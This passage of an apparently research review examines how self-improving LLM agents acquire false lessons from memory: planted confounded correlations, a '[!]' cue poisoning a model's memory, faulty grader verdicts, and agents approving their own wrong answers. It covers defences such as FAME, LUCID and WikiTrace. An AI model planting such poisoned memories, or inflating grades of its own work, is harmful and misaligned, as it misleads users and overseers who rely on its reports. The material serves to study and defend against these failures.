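Task type is a recorded confounder because it appears in memory. Other confounders were hidden. For example, well-trained agents both explored in a spiral and succeeded more often, but the records did not show how well trained they were. Selection produced a third type of correlation. A memory system that keeps short runs more often may retain runs in which the agent worked efficiently and runs in which an object happened to be nearby. This can create a link between the object's location and success that is absent from the full set of runs.

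The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks. The last three columns give the percentage of cases in which the model's reasoning followed the planted correlation.

| Memory system | Accuracy on original tasks | Recorded confounder | Hidden confounder | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
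| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory improved accuracy on the original tasks but also made the model much more likely to follow the planted correlations. The model without memory never saw the planted records, so some increase is unsurprising. A memory with similar records but no misleading correlation would be a better comparison.

Some test questions also call for a prediction rather than a choice of action. One is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent visited the fridge first. Answering "yes" can be reasonable if the type of task is unknown, because the visit is evidence about the type. But if the agent visits the fridge in order to succeed, it is acting on a false belief that the visit helps.

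The proposed remedy, CAMEL, changes how memory systems find relevant records. Many systems represent each record as a list of numbers, h, and retrieve the records whose numbers are most similar to those for the current situation. CAMEL subtracts the average μ of the records written at the same step:

h_new = h − μ

This removes what the records share because of the circumstances in which the agent wrote them. CAMEL also selects what to store by how new it is rather than by whether the run succeeded, which reduces the selection problem. It ranks records lower if they seem relevant mainly because of circumstances that vary between steps.

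On the household tasks with Llama 4 and G-Memory, CAMEL reduced reliance on hidden-confounder correlations from 57.6% to 38.3% and roughly halved reliance on the other two types. Accuracy on the original tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. The method is weaker when an attacker spreads misleading evidence over many steps, because the average for any one step then contains little of it.

### Detecting a false memory before the answer

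In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted a simpler cue. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model six film reviews as its memory and added the tag "[!]" to every positive one. At test time, they put the tag on negative reviews or removed it from positive ones. They did this with 40 sets of reviews and also ran the reverse experiment.

The FAME method measures how the model's internal activity changes between questions like those in its memory and the altered test questions, then checks whether the change is toward the answer that the false memory would suggest. It works before the model writes an answer.

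FAME's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen false memory than to a sound one, was 0.922 when the tag was on negative reviews and 0.966 when positive reviews had lost it. The best of five simpler methods scored 0.782 and 0.757 in the same two tests. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On misleading cues in mathematics and reasoning problems, FAME scored between 0.79 and 0.86. These figures measure how well FAME recognizes false memories, not how often the tag misled the model.

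FAME does not correct the errors it finds. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, and it needs test questions that separate the cue from the correct answer, so someone has to suspect the cue first.

In one case study by Tran and colleagues, every arithmetic example in the model's memory included a total that was doubled "on Tuesday". The test question mentioned Tuesday but did not call for doubling. The model correctly answered 50 with one to eight examples, but answered 100 with twelve or more. Every added example repeated the link between Tuesday and doubling, so more experience strengthened the false belief.

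## Repeated runs and log studies of agents that learn from memory

In Nakayashiki's experiment, one session wrote a lesson and another read it once. A working agent repeatedly does a task, writes a lesson, and reads that lesson before later tasks, which produce more lessons. An early error can therefore affect the runs that the agent learns from next. To see whether errors build up, researchers run whole agents on long series of benchmark tasks or study the logs of past runs. Many things change at once in these studies, so it is harder to tell which lesson caused which failure.

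### The same agent, run three times

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks. Nakayashiki adapted the writing instructions of the first, ReasoningBank. The second, Agent Workflow Memory, stores step-by-step procedures from successful runs only. The main benchmark, WebArena, has 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. After each task, the model that wrote the memories received the benchmark's verdict on whether the run had succeeded.

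Results varied between runs even without memory. GPT-5-mini solved 43.3% of the WebArena tasks in all three runs and 65.4% in at least one, so the outcome changed for more than a fifth of the tasks. On the 180 tasks that used the GitLab website, the best and worst runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

Across three benchmarks, memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and by more than half in 11 of them. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If memory had no effect and the scores were normally distributed, about 7 of the 24 comparisons would still show an increase of more than half. The evidence is weaker for two other models, where ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons. A single run can clearly be off by several points,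 with or without memory.

Some systems with a memory vary less between runs. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reran six memory systems that answer questions about a person's history, and their scores changed by only 0.85 points on average. One possible reason is that these systems do not learn from the success or failure of their own actions, so an early accident is less likely to affect later results.

### Easy tasks first

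Task order made a larger difference than memory did. The table shows average success rates over three runs for each order. Agents without memory treat each task separately, so the order does not affect them.

| Benchmark and memory | Default order | First shuffled order | Second shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8% | – | – |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
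| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9% | – | – |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks. Agents without memory solve around 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those after number 150. An agent with memory can therefore collect lessons from successes before it reaches the hard tasks, which may be why shuffling the tasks hurt performance so much. However, shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark with images.

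ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points in the default order could easily be due to chance. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in 23% of such experiments. After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

### How a false memory starts and spreads

Ye and colleagues also read some of the memories and found several that came from faulty scores. One task asked how much a customer had spent at a shop on a certain day. The agent found no orders and correctly answered "$0.00", but the checking program accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. In response, the agent stored advice to look for purchases made through other accounts, guest checkouts or other websites.

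An agent can also form a misleading memory when a faulty method succeeds. In the map tasks, when the website failed to show a route, the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, which gives distances on a sphere, and multiplied it by about 1.3 to estimate the driving distance. One task asked whether a university was within an hour's drive of the airport. The agent estimated 20 to 40 minutes, answered "yes" and received full reward. It stored the method as a "robust routing fallback", although such a rough estimate is much less useful when a task asks for an exact travel time.

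Whether this method entered the memory depended on chance, and the earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved it. On the map tasks, the average success rate was 53.2% without memory and 48.6% with ReasoningBank, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 1.3 to 3.9 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that the spread of this method contributed to the variation. To test this, they would have to delete the method from the memory and repeat the runs.

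Other memories contained advice that the agent could not follow, such as using a website's programming interface when it could only use a browser. The researchers tried to prevent such errors by giving the memory writer the marking criteria, the website's error messages and a list of methods to avoid. This raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Both results were below the 54.8% that agents achieved without memory.

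### Reflections about the wrong object

An agent can also get its own task wrong and keep repeating the error. In Reflexion, an early memory method, the agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The logs cover 134 environments, each with its own task, and up to 15 attempts at each by GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several years old.

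To find memories that had stopped changing, they defined a repetition rate:

repetition rate = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

Two reflections count as near copies if a text-similarity measure scores them at 0.85 or higher out of 1. Of the 50 environments in which the agent wrote any reflections, 16 had a repetition rate of at least 0.5. None of the 121 reflections in these 16 environments mentioned the correct object in the task. For example, one agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task appeared at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation.

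The result is somewhat uncertain because Dixit and colleagues do not say how often reflections named the right object in the other 34 environments. They also took the correct objects from the names of the game files, so a mismatch between files and logs could also produce the count of zero. Some reflections did name the right destination, which makes a complete mismatch less likely.

Environments with higher repetition rates also took more attempts to solve, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation comes from how repetition is measured, because an agent that succeeds on its second attempt has written only one reflection and cannot have repeated it.

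Running the 16 environments again without memory tests the effect of memory more directly. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs, so its reflections had probably held it back. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. However, the figures for the original runs conflict, because Dixit and colleagues count none of the 16 as solved but also list between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each one. If that list is correct, the original agents solved 12 of the 16 within ten attempts despite their false memories, compared with two for the agents without memory.

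### Failure signals extracted by a program

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the agent invents explanations because it learns only that it failed, not which step went wrong. They therefore wrote a program that listed the actions in each failed attempt that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. The agent received this list and the task description before it wrote its reflection.

The average repetition rate in the 16 environments fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object. The agent could copy the object from the task description in its instructions, which makes the 86% less impressive. It solved 3 of the 16 environments, only one more than without memory. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help but solved only two environments, so remembering the task correctly did not ensure that an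 agent could do it.

The researchers also tried the method on four programming problems, where the program extracted the failed test. The agent solved two of the four before the change and two after it, though not the same two. On the two problems where it still wrote reflections, its repetition rate rose from 0.5 to 0.75 on one and from 0.5 to 1 on the other. The evidence that extracted signals help agents solve more tasks is therefore weak.

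### Agents that grade their own memories

Many agents have no reliable outside score, so they have to judge their own runs. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The method for establishing the correct answers differed somewhat between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

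A simple model shows how this affects a memory. Let e be the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, ℓ the share of wrong answers that it approves, and s the share of right answers that it approves. The share of approved memories that are wrong is then

p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The researchers estimated these values for an agent that turns questions into database queries. Without false memories, the agent would be wrong 32% of the time. It approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The formula gives p = 28%.

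But false memories also cause new errors. The researchers estimated that the error rate rises with the share of false memories:

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

If 28% of approved memories are wrong, the error rate rises to 43%, which raises the share of wrong memories to 39%. When the calculation is repeated, the share settles at 45%, close to the 42% the researchers observed.

The 0.38 is the weak point because it comes from a correlation. The agent made more errors when more of the memories it retrieved were wrong. But it retrieves memories of similar questions, so wrong memories may also be a sign that the current question is hard. The same pattern held among questions of similar difficulty, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

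They then compared three versions of the agent on 1,534 questions. It answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory, so even an inflated memory helped slightly. The third version used LUCID, a method that withdraws approval from memories whose queries crash, return nothing, or search for a name that does not appear in the question. Of the memories it flagged, 90% were wrong, and accuracy rose to 56.9%. The gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so its size is uncertain. LUCID needs no extra attempts at the tasks, only checks on queries the agent has already written.

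### Why a stronger judge may not help

An alternative is to have a better model regrade the memories, but in one test this helped much less than checking outside evidence. Asadolahi and colleagues studied Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers, for which the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. The correlation rose to 0.32 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, to 0.27 when they averaged the scores of three GPT-5.4 models, and to 0.81 with a checker that looked up outside evidence.

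The difference lies in whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent's score for a memory is too high by b, and the judge's score is too high by βb + η, where η is an unrelated error. If the system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way toward the judge's score, the variance of the remaining error is

(1 − α(1 − β))² · Var(b) + α² · Var(η)

Adopting the judge's scores completely (α = 1) leaves only the judge's own noise if the judge shares none of the agent's errors (β = 0). With β = 0.5, a quarter of the original variance remains as well, and with β = 1, all of it does.

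### Agents that ignore their lessons

This evidence suggests that agents rely too much on what they have written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They altered the memories in four systems and measured how success rates changed. Removing or replacing full records of earlier runs usually caused a large drop, but agents did about as well when the researchers replaced short lessons with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols.

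ReasoningBank gives agents only short lessons. Agents did worse on all four groups of WebArena tasks when the researchers removed these lessons, but hardly any worse when the researchers replaced them with symbols. The agents seemed to benefit from having some text where the lessons had been, whatever its content.

These results are compatible with the evidence of harm, because an agent that can ignore symbols or advice about an unrelated task may still follow a false lesson that fits its situation. In Nakayashiki's experiment, where the lessons were about the choice the reader faced, most readers kept the better tool after a chance failure, but a minority switched because of the lesson.

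An average success rate can also hide opposite effects. If lessons help an agent solve five tasks that it would otherwise fail, and make it fail five that it would otherwise solve, the average stays the same. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that agents solved without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping tasks, they attributed 45% of these failures to distraction from the goal, 32% to wrong assumptions, and 23% to premature conclusions.

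*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* looked at 355 similar failures, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the runs and judged that the agent had followed a memory in 184 of these failures:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The memory was false | 70 |
| The agent misused a valid memory | 45 |
| The agent applied a valid memory outside its scope | 41 |
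| The agent overlooked a better memory | 28 |
| No link to any memory | 171 |

The last row shows that an agent may fail a task it has solved before for reasons other than memory. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding in three runs out of three, but it will still fail one run in five on average. Choosing tasks by past success therefore overstates the agent's reliability, just as choosing the best of several agents overstates that agent's score.

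### Linking lessons to their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* proposes WikiTrace, a memory system in which each lesson links to a summary and the full record of the run it came from. The agent has instructions to open these sources if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run.

The researchers tested it on eight sets of tasks, with three trials for each. They also measured regression, the share of tasks that agents usually solve without memory but fail in a new trial.

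| | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Regression | 9.7% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent again without memory. Both kinds of memory did better, so on balance they made agents more reliable on these tasks. Links reduced regression further and about halved the number of failures caused by false or misapplied lessons.

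The paper attributes the improvement to the linked records, but the agents with links also had extra instructions on when to doubt a lesson. Even when these agents never opened a source, they scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than agents with lessons only, so some of the benefit may come from the instructions. A fairer comparison would give the same instructions to agents without links.

WikiTrace needs no additional runs to test the lessons, and reading the sources made each task cost only 17% more than using the lessons alone. However, a record of one unlucky run cannot show how often the same action would succeed.

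### Testing a lesson before storing it

*When Should Agents Remember?* uses a method that takes more computation. It treats each lesson as a hypothesis about when to act differently, what to do and what should happen as a result. The agent temporarily tries the lesson on 8 cases where the lesson should help, 16 cases that look similar but may need different behavior, and 16 tasks that the agent can already solve. It stores the lesson only if the lesson helps in the first group and does little or no harm in the others. If the lesson helps but is too broad, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

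With the full procedure, 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful. Without the 16 contrasting cases, 10.6% were harmful, and success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.4%.

The test allows failures in at most 5% of the contrasting cases, so with 16 cases it allows none. A lesson that does harm in 10% of such cases still has about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) of passing.

Chance can also make the test reject harmless lessons. Suppose the agent runs each case once with the lesson and once without it, and every run independently succeeds 60% of the time. A lesson with no effect would appear harmful in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases, and would pass all 16 cases only about 1% of the time. To reduce this problem, the researchers use the same random seed for both runs where the environment allows it.

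Testing a lesson on 40 cases, with and without it, takes at least 80 runs. The system can propose up to three lessons per task, which brings the total to 240 runs, and narrowing a lesson adds another round of tests. In one analysis, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed. At 80 runs per proposed lesson, that is about 290 runs for each lesson stored.

### How many runs a sound lesson needs

Suppose an agent is trying to learn which of two tools is better, and their true success rates are 70% and 60%. If it runs each tool once, there is a 28% chance that only the better tool succeeds (0.7 × 0.4) and an 18% chance that only the worse one does (0.3 × 0.6). So when the results differ, the worse tool looks better about 39% of the time.

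Researchers usually plan an experiment so that it has only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are looking for. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of runs of each tool is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 70% and 60%, this gives 356 runs of each tool, or 712 in total. The number falls quickly as the difference grows:

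| Success rates | Runs of each tool |
|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 90% | 32 |

Extreme claims can be tested with even less evidence. If a tool normally succeeds 60% of the time, the probability of four failures in a row is only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. A single success disproves a lesson that a tool never works.

Trying both tools on the same tasks can also reduce the number of runs needed, because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. Suppose both tools succeed on 55% of tasks, only the better one succeeds on 15%, only the worse one on 5%, and neither on 25%. The success rates are still 70% and 60%, but only the 20% of tasks where the results differ help show which tool is better. About 155 runs of each tool are then enough, instead of 356. Pairing helps most when the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both tools,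 and it doesn't help if the results are independent.

Prior knowledge can save more runs. If the agent already knows from a long log that one tool succeeds 60% of the time, it only has to test the other. Detecting a success rate of 70% then takes about 182 new runs instead of 712. One run can be enough if it reveals how a tool works. For example, the agent can learn a file size limit from a single error message, provided the tool always applies that limit.

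The same reasoning applies to whole memory systems. Ye and colleagues' six runs suggest a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs. Reliably detecting a gain of 1.4 points would then take about a dozen runs with memory and a dozen without. At their estimate of $25 per WebArena run, this would cost at least $600.

An agent does not have to meet these standards before choosing. If it runs each tool 30 times and picks the one with more successes, it will choose the 70% tool over the 60% one about 79% of the time. If it stores the number of runs along with its preference, it can still revise that preference as later results come in.
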